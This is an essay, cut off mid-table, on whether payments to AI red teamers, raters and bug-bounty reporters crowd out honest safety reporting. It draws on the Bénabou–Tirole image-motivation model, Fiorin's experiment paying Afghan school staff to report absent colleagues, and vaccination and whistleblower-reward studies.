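# Do payments to red teamers, raters and bug reporters crowd out honest safety reporting?

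## How a payment can weaken or strengthen honest reporting

AI companies pay outsiders to tell them what is wrong with their models. Red teamers try to make a model misbehave to expose its flaws, usually under contract, for a fee or by the hour. Raters judge or label a model's outputs, for instance by marking which of two answers is more accurate, and earn money by the hour or by the item. Bug reporters respond to bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay for flaw reports that meet published rules, and they earn nothing unless the company accepts the report. In each role, the outsider knows something the company doesn't, and the company has only limited ways to check whether the outsider has reported all of it.

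A long line of research in psychology and economics suggests that paying people to do something can backfire. Richard Titmuss, a British social researcher, argued in 1970 that paying blood donors could reduce the supply of blood. Economists now use the term "crowding out" when a payment weakens a person's non-monetary reasons for acting. The person may still do as much as before, because the payment is itself a reason to act. The crowding out is "net" if the person does less in total. A payment can also strengthen the non-monetary reasons, which is called "crowding in", perhaps because people take the payment as a sign that someone values the work. The experiments come from other settings, including puzzles, schoolwork, paid jobs, blood donation, charity and vaccination, so it is hard to know how much of the research applies to safety reporting in AI.

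### Four measures of honest reporting

A payment can improve some aspects of honest reporting while weakening others. These aspects are volume (the number of reports), accuracy (how true they are), completeness (whether the reporter withholds anything relevant) and reach (who hears about them).

A payment can bring in more reports while making them less accurate and less widely shared, as an invented case shows. A hobbyist sends a developer two careful reports a month about flaws in its chatbot, both real, and later describes the flaws on a public website. The developer then offers $1,000 for each confirmed jailbreak (an input that makes a model ignore its safety rules), on condition that the finder keeps it confidential. The hobbyist now sends ten reports a month, of which four are real. The developer gets five times as many reports and learns of twice as many real flaws, but accuracy has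 dropped from 100% to 40%, and someone at the company has to do the triage, checking which reports are real and how serious they are. The hobbyist has also noticed that the chatbot gives bad medical advice, but never writes this up because the bounty doesn't cover it. Neither the jailbreaks nor the bad medical advice is made public, so other developers, whose models may have the same flaws, don't learn of them.

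Payment may do more to increase the number of reports than to improve their accuracy. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014), a meta-analysis covering 40 years of research, found that incentives were the better predictor of how much people produced, while intrinsic motivation (doing a thing for its own sake) explained more of the variation in how well they did it. Intrinsic motivation also mattered less where pay depended directly on performance, as it does in a bounty. These correlations do not prove that pay lowers quality, but they suggest that a company which counts reports will see the benefits of paying before it sees any harm to quality.

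### The Bénabou–Tirole model

Why would adding a reason to act ever make someone less likely to act? The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole give an answer that needs no irrationality. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, suppose that people do public-spirited things partly because they care about the result or enjoy the doing, partly for any reward, and partly out of image motivation, the wish to look public-spirited to others or to themselves. A person chooses a level of participation $a$ to maximise

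$$(v_a + v_y y)\,a - C(a) + \mu_a E[v_a \mid a, y] - \mu_y E[v_y \mid a, y].$$

Here $a$ might be the number of reports someone sends, or 1 for reporting and 0 for staying silent. $y$ is the payment per unit of $a$, $v_a$ is how much the person intrinsically values contributing, and $v_y$ is how much they value money. $C(a)$ measures the time and effort that contributing takes.

The last two terms represent the image motive. $E[v_a \mid a, y]$ is the public spirit an observer would infer from the act and the payment, and $E[v_y \mid a, y]$ is the love of money they would infer. The weight $\mu_a$ measures how much the person wants to seem public-spirited, and $\mu_y$ measures how much they want to avoid seeming greedy. Both weights are larger when the act is more visible. The argument also covers anonymous reporters, because the observer can be the reporter at a later date, who remembers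 sending the report better than the reasons for sending it.

With no payment, $v_y$ drops out of the decision. Only a person with a high $v_a$ would go to the trouble, so the act is good evidence of public spirit. Once there is a payment, the observer can work out only the sum $v_a + v_y y$, and a keen reporter might be generous or might just want the money. In the version that Bénabou and Tirole solve exactly, with both traits normally distributed and independent of each other, the weight that observers give to the act as evidence of public spirit is

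$$\rho(y) = \frac{1}{1 + y^2 \sigma_y^2 / \sigma_a^2},$$

where $\sigma_y$ and $\sigma_a$ measure how widely people differ in their love of money and in their public spirit. The weight is 1 when nobody is paying and shrinks as $y$ grows.

When the only choice is whether to report, a person reports if the intrinsic value, the value of the payment and the image value add up to at least the cost. Take a reporter with an intrinsic value of 40, an image value of 30 and a cost of 60, for whom each unit of payment adds one unit of value. Suppose any payment cuts the image value to 5.

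| Payment | Intrinsic value | Image value | Total | Cost | Reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 | 70 | 60 | Yes |
| 10 | 40 | 5 | 55 | 60 | No |
| 20 | 40 | 5 | 65 | 60 | Yes |

The reporter files no report when offered a payment of 10 but files one when offered 20. The break-even payment is 15, and any smaller payment is worse than none. A payment of 20 still causes crowding out, since the reporter loses 25 of image value, but it no longer prevents the report. For simplicity, the example holds the image value at 5 for both payments. In the full model, it would keep changing as the payment rose.

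For a whole population, Bénabou and Tirole set the cost at $ka^2/2$ and find average participation of

$$\frac{\bar v_a + \bar v_y y}{k} + \mu_a\,\rho(y) - \mu_y\,\chi(y),$$

where bars mark averages and $\chi(y) = y\,(\sigma_y^2/\sigma_a^2)\,\rho(y)$ is the weight that observers give to the act as evidence of greed. One of the cases they plot has $k = 1$, $\bar v_a = 4$, $\bar v_y = 3$, $\sigma_y/\sigma_a = 0.2$, $\mu_a = 44$ and $\mu_y = 0$. Average participation is then 48 with no reward. It sinks to about 40 at a reward of 7 and does not get back to 48 until the reward nears 13. With a weak enough image motive the dip vanishes and more money always brings more participation.

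The slope of average participation at a reward of zero is $\bar v_y/k - \mu_y(\sigma_y/\sigma_a)^2$. If people differ much more in their love of money than in their public spirit, the second term can exceed the first even when $\mu_y$ is small. A token payment then produces less participation on average than no payment.

Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson as a close match. It gave 238 people the chance to join a blood-donor programme. Without payment, 52% of women and 28% of men agreed. When offered about $7, 30% of women and 37% of men agreed, though the men's increase was not statistically significant. When people could pass the fee on to a cancer charity, the women's figure returned to 53%. The match depends on the assumption that women have more at stake in appearing caring, which the experiment did not measure. Still, the women's recovery makes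 sense if the fee had made giving blood look less caring, and would be hard to explain if the fee had destroyed their concern for patients.

### Other reasons why reporting can get worse

If reports fall in number or quality after a company starts paying, crowding out is one of several possible causes, and the others call for different remedies.

Some people refuse money for an act they think is right because taking money for it seems wrong. This moral aversion to rewards appeared in an experiment that offered Afghan school employees money to report absent colleagues. People who feel it may want to report as much as ever. Letting them report and decline the fee would help, but the evidence from blood donors suggests that this option also helps people who worry about their image, so its success would not show which of the two concerns was present. People can also disapprove of a payment that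 works. Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *What money shouldn't buy?*, found that the public opposes payments for healthy behaviour that it correctly believes to be effective, and that policymakers were, if anything, more opposed.

A payment can also change who takes part. Suppose ten regulars send one report each, and eight of the reports are real. A bounty then attracts forty newcomers, who also send one each, and four of theirs are real. The confirmed rate (the share of reports that the recipient accepts as real) falls from 80% to 24%, even though the regulars' motivation and behavior haven't changed and the company learns of four more real flaws. A payment can also draw in one reporter while driving another away. Suppose the worked example includes a second person with an intrinsic value of 20, who values each unit of money four times as highly as the first. This person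 stays silent without a payment (20 + 30 = 50, against a cost of 60) but reports for a payment of 10 (20 + 40 + 5 = 65), which is the payment that drives the first reporter away. The number of reports stays at one. Bénabou and Tirole cite a 1973 study of blood donors by William Upton that found a similar pattern, in which a cash reward brought in new donors but reduced donations by people who had regularly given for free. Only a comparison that follows the same people before and after the payment is introduced can separate the effect of newcomers from a change in the regulars' motivation.

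Payments can also shift effort from one kind of work to another. A red teamer who works forty hours a week and earns a bonus for jailbreaks will spend fewer of those hours looking for biased or misleading answers. *Incentives for prosocial activities*, an economist's overview from IZA World of Labor, treats this substitution as a real concern even where incentives do not damage motivation, because people may drop one good deed to do another that pays. In AI testing, the resulting reports would be less complete. The company would need to pay for more kinds of findings, since lowering the rate would not close the gap.

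Payment can also attract false claims, and a person who invents a flaw for money may never have had a public-spirited motive to lose. The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports after problems with false ones. How common such lying is depends a great deal on who is reporting. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019), by Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond, pooled 90 experiments with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. In the typical design, a participant rolls a die in private and earns more for reporting a higher number. The experimenter cannot tell whether any one participant lied but can compare all the reports with what fair dice would give. On average, people passed up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

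That is reassuring about raters and contract red teamers, whom a company recruits roughly as an experimenter recruits subjects. It is much less reassuring about open bounties, because anyone can enter, one person can send a hundred reports, and dishonest people have the most reason to take part.

### When a payment strengthens the motive

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed cognitive evaluation theory, which starts from people's needs to feel competent and to feel that their actions are their own. According to the theory, people who take a reward as information about how well they did feel more competent and become more interested in the task. If they take it as an attempt to control them, they feel they have less choice and lose interest. On this view, the same $5,000 could crowd in interest if it came with an engineer's note on what the report revealed and how the company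 fixed the problem, or crowd it out if it came with a quota and a deadline.

In *Exploring the Impact of Rewards on Developers' Proactive AI Accountability Behavior*, Nguyen, Lins and colleagues (2024) apply the theory to people who build AI systems. By proactive accountability they mean explaining and justifying one's decisions about a system without waiting for someone to demand it. They propose that rewards raise developers' sense of competence and autonomy, that sanctions lower both, and that the intrinsic motivation resulting from competence and autonomy leads to more proactive accountability. They identify bug bounties as a promising reward, based on the computer security literature. They planned to test the propositions in an experiment with AI developers but report no data.

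The propositions about rewards look optimistic given the evidence behind the theory. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies. Its main measure was free-choice behaviour, meaning how much people kept at a task when they were free to do something else. Positive feedback raised it by 0.33 standard deviations. Expected tangible rewards lowered it by 0.40 when they depended on taking part, 0.36 when they depended on finishing and 0.28 when they depended on doing well. A rater's hourly wage resembles the first kind, a rate per item the second and a bounty the third. The support for crowding in therefore comes mainly from praise, not from expected tangible rewards such as bounties. Nguyen and colleagues do limit their claim about autonomy to rewards that put no pressure on people, and a bounty that nobody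 has to enter may qualify. But their subjects are a company's own developers, whose relationship with the company differs from that of an outsider hunting for bugs.

The 1999 figures describe what people do when the reward no longer drives their choice, but a company may care only about what it gets while it pays. The distinction matters most for flaws outside a bounty's rules, because people are no longer paid to report them.

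*Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2003) models how payment can crowd motivation out or in, depending on what people infer from the offer. Workers who believe the payer knows more about the task may take a generous offer as a sign that the task is unpleasant or that the payer doubts their drive, which crowds motivation out. This requires the payer to be better informed, and more inclined to offer rewards when the task is bad or the worker weak. If payers instead reserve rewards for promising people and worthwhile tasks, an offer is a good sign and crowds motivation in. By this reasoning, a developer that pays the most for the flaws it fears most also gives reporters a credible signal of which flaws matter.

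In Bénabou and Tirole's 2006 model, payment can also work through shame. The model distinguishes admirable acts, which only a few unusually generous people perform, from respectable acts, which nearly everyone performs, so that those who don't are disgraced. Payment tends to weaken the desire to look good as a motive for admirable acts. For respectable acts, it persuades some of the holdouts to take part, which makes the rest look worse and puts more pressure on them to join. A volunteer who spends weekends testing someone else's chatbot is probably doing something admirable, while a contracted red teamer who reports everything they find is doing what colleagues expect, so payment can do much less damage to the red teamer's image.

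### Experiments on fines, giving and vaccination

The best-known field evidence concerns a penalty for late pickups, which Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Six centres introduced a fine for parents who collected their children late, and four did not. According to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's summary, *A Fine Is A Price*, lateness rose when the fine came in and stayed up after the centres dropped it. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, restates the original explanation that the fine worked as a price and turned the extra care into something parents could buy. If that is right, a company that opens a bounty and later closes it may not get its old volunteers back.

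Ten centres is a small sample, though, and results have differed elsewhere. When a French city fined late parents at its municipal day-care centres, lateness fell. The city had consulted parents beforehand, explained that the fine was a response to the trouble lateness caused staff, and scaled it to the length of the delay and the family's income. It also kept the option of exclusion, so paying the fine did not simply buy the right to be late.

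An experiment called Click for Charity tested image motivation more directly. For up to five minutes, 161 Princeton undergraduates pressed pairs of keys, and each pair earned money for a charity. Some were also paid themselves. Students worked either in private or knowing that they would have to tell the room how much they had raised and whether they had earned anything themselves. Among students working for a charity that they thought their peers approved of, being seen raised the average for those without personal pay from 548 pairs in private to 822 in public. Personal pay raised the private average to 740. The public average was 702 with pay, but the drop from 822 was not statistically significant.

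The students could have done more, since another group, working for large cash bonuses, averaged 1,290 pairs. A looser version with 151 people on exercise bikes at a university gym gave the same pattern. Pay added about half a mile to the distance people rode in a private room and nothing in the open gym. Pay crowded out the image motive but did not reduce total effort. Pay and public credit therefore seem to be partial substitutes, and a company that offers reporters both may get less than the sum of their separate effects. The result could reverse in a community where a large bounty is a mark of skill, because there the money would improve a reporter's image.

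The most careful searches for side effects of payment come from vaccination research. In *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*, Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2023) followed up a Swedish trial of 5,019 people. The trial had offered 1,131 of them 200 kronor (about $24) for a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, which raised uptake by 4 percentage points. The researchers checked whether the offer had reduced later unpaid doses, flu shots, blood donation, sense of civic duty or trust, or had made people feel coerced. They found no harm across 21 estimates and could rule out harm as large as 0.2 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered small. *Incentives to Vaccinate*, by Campos-Mercade, Meier and Meier, reports a larger effect on uptake in an experiment with 5,324 people. A guaranteed $20 raised uptake by 13 percentage points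 at first and 9 in the long run, without harming later vaccination, and it worked better than lotteries or prosocial incentives.

Most of the results in which payment made people less willing to vaccinate come from asking them to imagine being paid. *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) found that one in seven of 513 vaccine-hesitant adults were willing to have the vaccine for nothing but declined it when asked to consider a payment. Thinking about the payment also lowered their belief in the vaccine's safety by 9 percentage points. National surveys in Central Asia, which Immunization Economics describes in *Cash incentives may reduce COVID-19 vaccination intentions in some contexts*, found that hypothetical cash cut people's intention to vaccinate by up to 22% in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, though not measurably in Tajikistan. Most respondents in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan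 also disapproved of paying people to vaccinate, so moral aversion may account for part of the drop. Results from real offers deserve more weight than results from imagined ones. Even so, the 513 adults were all hesitant already, and the harm was concentrated in groups that included those who trusted the vaccine least, so a payment may do more damage where people are already suspicious of what the payer wants them to do.

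One trial with real money did find a negative effect, but on people who were not offered the money. *Financial Incentives for COVID-19 Vaccination* (Ternovski, Jilke and colleagues, 2025) covered 41,548 people, nearly all the adults in Ravensburg, Germany. The city offered up to €40 to one person at each of about 5,000 randomly chosen addresses. The offer had no detectable effect on the people who received it, but their housemates were 0.29 percentage points less likely to get a booster at the advertised events. This gap came entirely from the first event, which had long queues, and disappeared once the researchers counted extra events that the city added later, so the housemates may have just put off going. A study of bounties that tracks only the people who earn the money would miss any effect on the people around them.

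Another reason for caution about the encouraging result from Sweden is that a vaccine protects the person who takes it as well as the public. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup argue in *Why Incentives Don't Crowd Out Prosocial Motivation When Behavior is Driven by Mixed Motives* that crowding out is unlikely when an act serves both. Reporting that a chatbot helps strangers plan a poisoning has no comparable benefit for the reporter, so it is more like giving blood. But many bug reporters are building a career, so their motives were mixed before anyone offered them money.

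In the wider research on incentives, pay has little effect on performance on average. *Financial Incentives and Performance* (Cala, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) combines 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies and corrects them for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones. The effect of pay on performance was roughly zero in field experiments and positive but tiny in laboratory experiments, with a partial correlation of 0.07. However, an average over so many tasks can hide large effects in both directions, and it gives little guidance on people who would never have looked at the model without a bounty.

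Paying for some reports may make reporting less complete. Lancker (2025) ran a donation game in which the incentive applied only up to a certain level of giving, and found that people also gave less beyond that level. The drop was largest among the more generous donors and those of higher social status. In AI testing, the equivalent would be fewer reports of flaws that fall outside a bounty's rules, and the most generous volunteers are the people most likely to have been reporting those flaws without pay.

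## Afghan school employees paid to report absent colleagues

Giving blood and getting vaccinated harm nobody else, but reporting wrongdoing can cost someone their job. People might therefore refuse to do it for money even if they would have done it for free. Stefano Fiorin, an economist at Bocconi University in Milan, tested this with employees of Afghanistan's Ministry of Education, offering some of them a small reward for each absent colleague they named. *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* (Fiorin 2022) found that the reward reduced reporting when a report might harm the colleague.

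In May 2018 a survey company made surprise visits to about 400 schools in the Afghan provinces of Kandahar, Nangarhar and Parwan and found 28% of employees absent. Some had good reasons, such as illness or threats to their safety. Others were working second jobs, and connections with school administrators often shielded them from punishment. Their colleagues had reason to complain, since pupils lost teaching and the remaining staff had to mind the absentees' classes. But complaining meant informing on someone they worked with every day, often in a small, close-knit community.

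### The experiment

For the experiment, Fiorin chose 151 schools where the visitors had found at least six employees present and at least seven absent. Between July and September 2018, surveyors phoned the employees who had been present, and 2,040 of them completed the survey. The surveyor read out ten colleagues' names and asked whether each had been at work every day of the previous week. Seven of the ten had been absent during the May visit, but the surveyor did not reveal this. Every respondent was promised confidentiality.

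Half of the employees, chosen at random, were also offered 100 afghanis in phone credit (about $1.30, or two hours' pay) for each colleague they reported absent. Nobody checked the reports before paying for them.

A second random draw decided what the surveyors told employees about how their answers would be used. They told a third that the answers were only for an academic study and would never reach the ministry. They told the other two-thirds that the names might go to the ministry and that their colleagues might face a penalty, such as a small pay cut or dismissal. No names went to the ministry, and the surveyors told everyone this at the end of the call.

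The table gives the share of employees in each group who reported at least one colleague absent in the previous week. The changes are calculated from unrounded figures.

| | No reward | Reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 6.4% | 12.1% | +5.7 points |
| Possible punishment | 15.2% | 10.5% | −4.8 points |

The bottom row alone shows that paying for reports can produce fewer of them, but not why. The same offer nearly doubled reporting in the top row, where it should have reduced reporting if the staff found $1.30 insultingly little or thought it wrong to inform on anyone for money, whatever the consequences. The most informative figure is therefore the difference between the two changes, which statisticians call the interaction. It is 10.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9, and its cause must be something that differed between the rows. If the reward had added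 5.7 points in both rows, 20.9% of the paid employees in the bottom row would have reported someone, but only half that share did.

Unpaid employees were more than twice as likely to report a colleague when the ministry might act on the report, which suggests that many of them wanted something done about absence. Among paid employees, this effect disappeared, and the remaining difference between 12.1% and 10.5% is small enough to be chance.

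Staff might have warned one another about the survey between calls, so Fiorin looked separately at the first participant at each school. When punishment was possible, 11.1% of these people reported someone when unpaid and 3.5% when paid. This drop is in the same direction as in the full sample, but the group is too small for it to be statistically significant on its own.

### Accuracy and completeness

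Paying employees for every name they report, whether or not the report is true, gives them an incentive to make false reports. Fiorin had no definitive record of who had been at work in a given week, so he checked the reports against three other sources: up to three surprise visits to each school, payroll records of a food allowance that staff earn only on days they work, and other employees' answers about the same colleague.

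The reports contained real information. In the unpaid group with no punishment, employees were 1.4 points more likely to report a colleague who had missed every surprise visit than one who had missed none. They also agreed with one another about twice as much as they would have by picking names at random. The link between the reports and the payroll records was too weak to distinguish from chance, perhaps because school administrators left many absences unrecorded.

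The reward did not measurably change any of these relationships. For reports of absence, though, the test was weak. Fiorin estimates that it could reliably detect only changes in accuracy of about 2 points or more, and the whole link was 1.4 points. The reward could therefore have made these reports no better than guesses without the test detecting it.

Employees' statements vouching for colleagues provide firmer evidence. Employees were 12.8 points less likely to say that someone had been at work all week if that person had missed every surprise visit, and the reward changed this gap by an estimated one point or less. So there is no sign that paying $1.30 a name produced many false accusations, and it is unlikely to have done so, since paid employees in the bottom row accused fewer people than unpaid ones did.

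The reward seems to have made reports of absence less complete. When punishment was possible, it raised the chance that an employee would vouch for a given colleague from 77.7% to 81.8%. Explicit reports of absence fell from 2.7% to 1.4%, and noncommittal answers such as "I don't know" fell from 19.6% to 16.8%. The offers were assigned at random, so colleagues' true attendance should have been about the same in both groups. Some paid employees may have thought harder and remembered seeing the person, but the fall in reports of absence suggests that others covered for colleagues they would have reported without payment.

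### Why the reward backfired

On later visits to the schools, surveyors asked employees whether it was right to report absent colleagues. Of those who answered, 41.7% thought unpaid reporting was wrong, and 69.0% thought paid reporting was wrong. More than a third of those who objected to paid reporting called it immoral, and another 18.3% said they would report only if there were no reward. Everyone heard the question about unpaid reporting first, which may have widened the gap. A quarter of the staff refused to answer the question about rewards.

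These opinions predicted what people had done on the phone. In schools where most colleagues objected to paid reporting, the reward cut the reporting rate from 16.3% to 7.4% when punishment was possible. Where only a minority objected, the rate was 15.2% without the reward and 15.9% with it. Opinions made no detectable difference when reports could not lead to punishment. The pattern also held across ethnic groups. In schools with a Tajik majority, where 90% of staff opposed paid reporting, the rate fell from 15.3% to 5.3%. In schools with a Pashtun majority, where 61% opposed it, it fell from 15.2% to 11.5%.

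This is the best evidence that moral aversion to rewards caused the damage. It is weaker than the evidence in the table, because Fiorin could not assign opinions at random and schools with different opinions may have differed in other ways. Fiorin (2018) registered the plan for the trial, *Local Monitoring of Teacher Attendance in Afghanistan*, as the calls were starting. The plan included the comparison between rewards with and without punishment, but its public part does not mention moral aversion, and the split by school opinion looks like a later idea.

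The size of the penalty seems to have mattered little. Some employees were told that a colleague they reported might lose 20 afghanis, a fifth of the reward for reporting, and others that the colleague might lose their job. The reward lowered reporting by 4.1 points with the small penalty and by 5.4 points with the large one, a difference that is not statistically significant. Fiorin takes this to mean that people objected to profiting from even slight harm to a colleague.

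Several other explanations fit less well, including that the reward made reporting seem more dangerous. Before reading out the names, the surveyors asked employees whether they expected trouble if they reported someone. Three-quarters did, despite the promise of confidentiality. When punishment was possible, the share was almost the same without the reward (74.4%) as with it (75.8%). The reward also reduced reporting by a similar amount among people who expected trouble and people who didn't, although the second group was too small to give a clear result alone.

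Employees might also have inferred something about the ministry or their colleagues from the reward. If they thought it meant the ministry was serious about absence, they should have reported more, since unpaid staff reported more when the ministry might act. If they thought it meant hardly anyone else was reporting, Fiorin argues, they should have reported less in both rows. This last argument is not conclusive, because someone who learns that colleagues disapprove of informing may care about their disapproval only when informing can hurt somebody.

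The reward was large enough to persuade some people in the top row, but a larger one might still have worked in the bottom row. A payment of $100 might have outweighed the moral objection, or it might have strengthened it.

Fiorin does not fully rule out the possibility that the reward crowded out a sense of civic duty towards the pupils. This explanation fits the table as well as moral aversion does. A report that never reaches the ministry does nothing for pupils, so employees in the top row had little sense of duty to crowd out. The reward could also have crowded out a wish to look public-spirited, even though the reports were confidential. Fiorin prefers moral aversion because so many employees objected to the money itself, and because the reward backfired only where those objections were common. That is persuasive, but people who call a payment immoral may partly mean that it devalues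 a duty.

Laboratory work supports the idea that people value money less when someone else suffers for it. In *A computational account of how individuals resolve the dilemma of dirty money*, Siegel, van der Plas and colleagues (2022) analysed the choices of 28 people who could earn more by accepting more electric shocks, either for themselves or for a stranger in the next room. Participants were less willing to take the extra money when the stranger would get the shocks. In a further study, people were more willing to take such money if it went to a children's cancer charity.

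A reward that employees could pass on to their school might therefore have done less damage in Afghanistan. Fiorin did not test one, and the comparison with shocking a stranger is loose, because reporting an absent teacher may help a whole class, while a shock does no good.

### Who is harmed by a report about an AI system?

The Afghan employees reported on people, whereas most AI flaw reports concern products, which a developer can fix without knowing who made the mistake. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and built a shared one. They define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of some policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. They say that a developer needs to know which model and version the reporter used, and how the reporter got access to it, to fix the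 flaw.

Fiorin studied nobody who was reporting on a product, so any conclusion about paying red teamers, raters and bug reporters is inference. The closest match in AI is a company that pays its employees to report one another. If it offered $5,000 to any engineer who reported that a safety test was skipped before a release, an engineer who knew which teammate skipped it would be in much the same position as the Afghan staff. The report could protect the public, but it could also get the teammate fired, and the engineer would profit from that.

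Such an engineer might hesitate even without the money. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues, 2021), a review of 217 studies of whistleblowing, found that people are less inclined to report a wrongdoer they are close to, and that fear of hurting a colleague also discourages them. Most of the studies asked about imagined situations or general attitudes, so they are better evidence of intentions than of behaviour.

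Outside raters and red teamers can face the same problem, because it depends on whether a report is likely to hurt someone the reporter knows. A rater offered a bonus for exposing another rater's made-up answers would be informing on a peer, and so would a red teamer offered one for reporting that a teammate faked a result.

A stranger's jailbreak report fits neither row of the table. Reports in the top row could neither hurt a colleague nor help pupils, while those in the bottom row could do both. A jailbreak report can help the public without hurting anyone the reporter knows, a combination Fiorin did not test.

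Moral aversion and crowded-out civic duty both remain possible explanations, and which one is right therefore matters more for bug bounties than it did for the schools. If the Afghan employees disliked profiting from harm to a colleague, a bounty for jailbreaks should not provoke the same reaction. If the reward crowded out their sense of duty, a bounty might do the same to volunteers who report jailbreaks as a public service. The differences between schools favour moral aversion, so the Afghan result is probably a poor guide to the effects of most bounties and a much better reason for caution about paying employees to name colleagues.

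Another difference is that surveyors phoned the Afghan staff and asked about particular people, while a bug reporter has to find the flaw and report it unprompted. Because a bounty depends on the company accepting the report, the money might feel more like a wage for good work, although none of the Afghan employees who explained their views on rewards mentioned whether anyone would verify the reports. The schools were also unusually close-knit workplaces with many absentees, in a country at war. An AI company's staff might view paid reporting much more or less favorably.

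Since opinions predicted where the reward would backfire, Fiorin suggests surveying people's attitudes before introducing one. An AI developer could do this at fairly little expense by asking its staff, anonymously, whether they would think it wrong to accept money for reporting a colleague. If most said yes, a reward would probably backfire.

A reward that brought in more reports might also do harm that the company would be slow to notice. Todesco's *Never for Money! When You Should Not Reward Whistleblowers* cites Fiorin's warning that a reporting scheme could spread distrust among colleagues. Members of a safety team who distrust each other may stop admitting mistakes, and the company would then learn less from ordinary conversation even as it received more paid reports.

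Protecting employees from retaliation may be a better use of the company's effort than rewarding them. Afghan employees who expected trouble were about 8.3 percentage points less likely to report a colleague than those who didn't, a larger difference than the reward made in either direction. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so removing the fear would not necessarily close the gap. The promise of confidentiality had failed to reassure most employees, and many AI reporting channels offer no more than that. Only three of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed let people report anonymously.

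## Rewards for whistleblowers, in the laboratory and in law

The United States protects many whistleblowers from retaliation and also pays some of them. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can collect up to 30% of what the government recovers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also pay for tips. Few other countries offer such rewards, partly because officials worry that money will attract malicious tips or draw employees away from their companies' own reporting channels. Two experiments seem to give conflicting results about whether such rewards work.

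### A reward for every report

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, ran a laboratory experiment with 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Participants were grouped into small firms, each with a manager and two employees, who began with shared tasks meant to build some loyalty, such as telling paintings by Klee from paintings by Kandinsky. Six other people in each session played the public. The manager could double the firm's shared fund by solving hard multiplication problems or by "breaking the law", which took $1 from each member of the public. Employees received part of the fund, so they also stood to gain if the manager broke the law.

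Each of the 206 employees said whether they would report a manager who broke the law before finding out what their own manager had done. A report cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. In some sessions the employee also earned a $5 reward for reporting, for a net gain of $2.50. The researchers also varied whether members of the public knew that the crime cost them money, and whether they could send a whistleblower a smiling or frowning face.

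The table gives the share of employees willing to report. Each percentage comes from between 20 and 34 people.

| The public | No reward | Reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of its losses, no messages | 19% | 59% | +40 points |
| Unaware of its losses, messages | 9% | 40% | +31 points |
| Aware of its losses, no messages | 23% | 21% | −2 points |
| Aware of its losses, messages | 18% | 57% | +39 points |

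Bénabou and Tirole's model suggests that people who are offered a reward for reporting should be less motivated by an audience. But when the public knew of its losses, the prospect of messages raised reporting from 21% to 57% among employees who were offered a reward, and made little difference among those who were not.

The public did not think less of whistleblowers for being paid, either. An earlier version of the paper, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017), covers 324 participants and reports the messages they sent. Among people who knew of their losses, 33% sent a smiling face to an unpaid whistleblower and 72% to a paid one. The researchers suggest that the reward marked reporting as the right thing to do, which would be a form of crowding in. These percentages come from only a few dozen people, though. The wish for approval was also not universal, since right-leaning students responded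 only to money, while left-leaning students responded to the prospect of messages. The same pattern appeared among 153 students in Texas.

The reward had no effect in the condition where the public knew of its losses but could not send messages. Butler and colleagues did not predict this and can only guess at the reason. One possibility they suggest is that employees felt a stronger moral reason to report when the public knew about the harm, and that the money crowded this reason out. The comparison rests on 46 employees, so it needs repeating. But anyone planning to reward confidential reports about obvious public dangers should take the result seriously, because those reports are made under the same conditions.

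The experiment left out much of what makes whistleblowing hard. Employees could not lose their jobs and did not have to gather evidence. They also could not make false reports, because their choice took effect only if the manager had broken the law. The results therefore cover only the number of reports, not their accuracy. The certainty of the manager's guilt may also help explain why the students were willing to report for money, while the Afghan school employees in Fiorin's experiment became less willing to report absent colleagues when offered payment.

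### A reward with a minimum

In the laboratory firms, every report earned the reward. Real programmes usually set a threshold. The SEC pays only when a case leads to more than $1 million in penalties, and the main IRS programme only when more than $2 million is in dispute. Berger, Perreault and Wainberg tested the effect of such a threshold in *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* (2017). They gave participants a short invented story about someone who discovers a fraud by a superior, and asked how likely that person was to report it through a hotline. The participants were 166 graduate accounting students, according to ASIS International's *Whistleblowing* (2018).

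Participants thought a report was more likely when the whistleblower would receive a reward. But when a reward scheme existed and the fraud was too small to qualify, they thought a timely report was less likely than if there had been no scheme.

James Wainberg, one of the three researchers, explains this in the university's announcement (Hellegaard 2017). He argues that when money is mentioned, people weigh what they stand to gain and lose instead of asking what is right, so reporting a fraud seems not worthwhile if it earns no reward.

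An example with invented numbers shows why this is worse than ordinary crowding out. Suppose an accountant rates the personal drawbacks of reporting a fraud at 60 and the duty to report it at 70, and so reports it. A new scheme then offers a reward worth 100 for reporting frauds above $1 million, and thinking about the money lowers the accountant's sense of duty to 30.

| Size of fraud | Duty | Reward | Total | Cost | Reports? |
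|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any size, no scheme | 70 | 0 | 70 | 60 | Yes |
| $2 million, with scheme | 30 | 100 | 130 | 60 | Yes |
| $500,000, with scheme | 30 | 0 | 30 | 60 | No |

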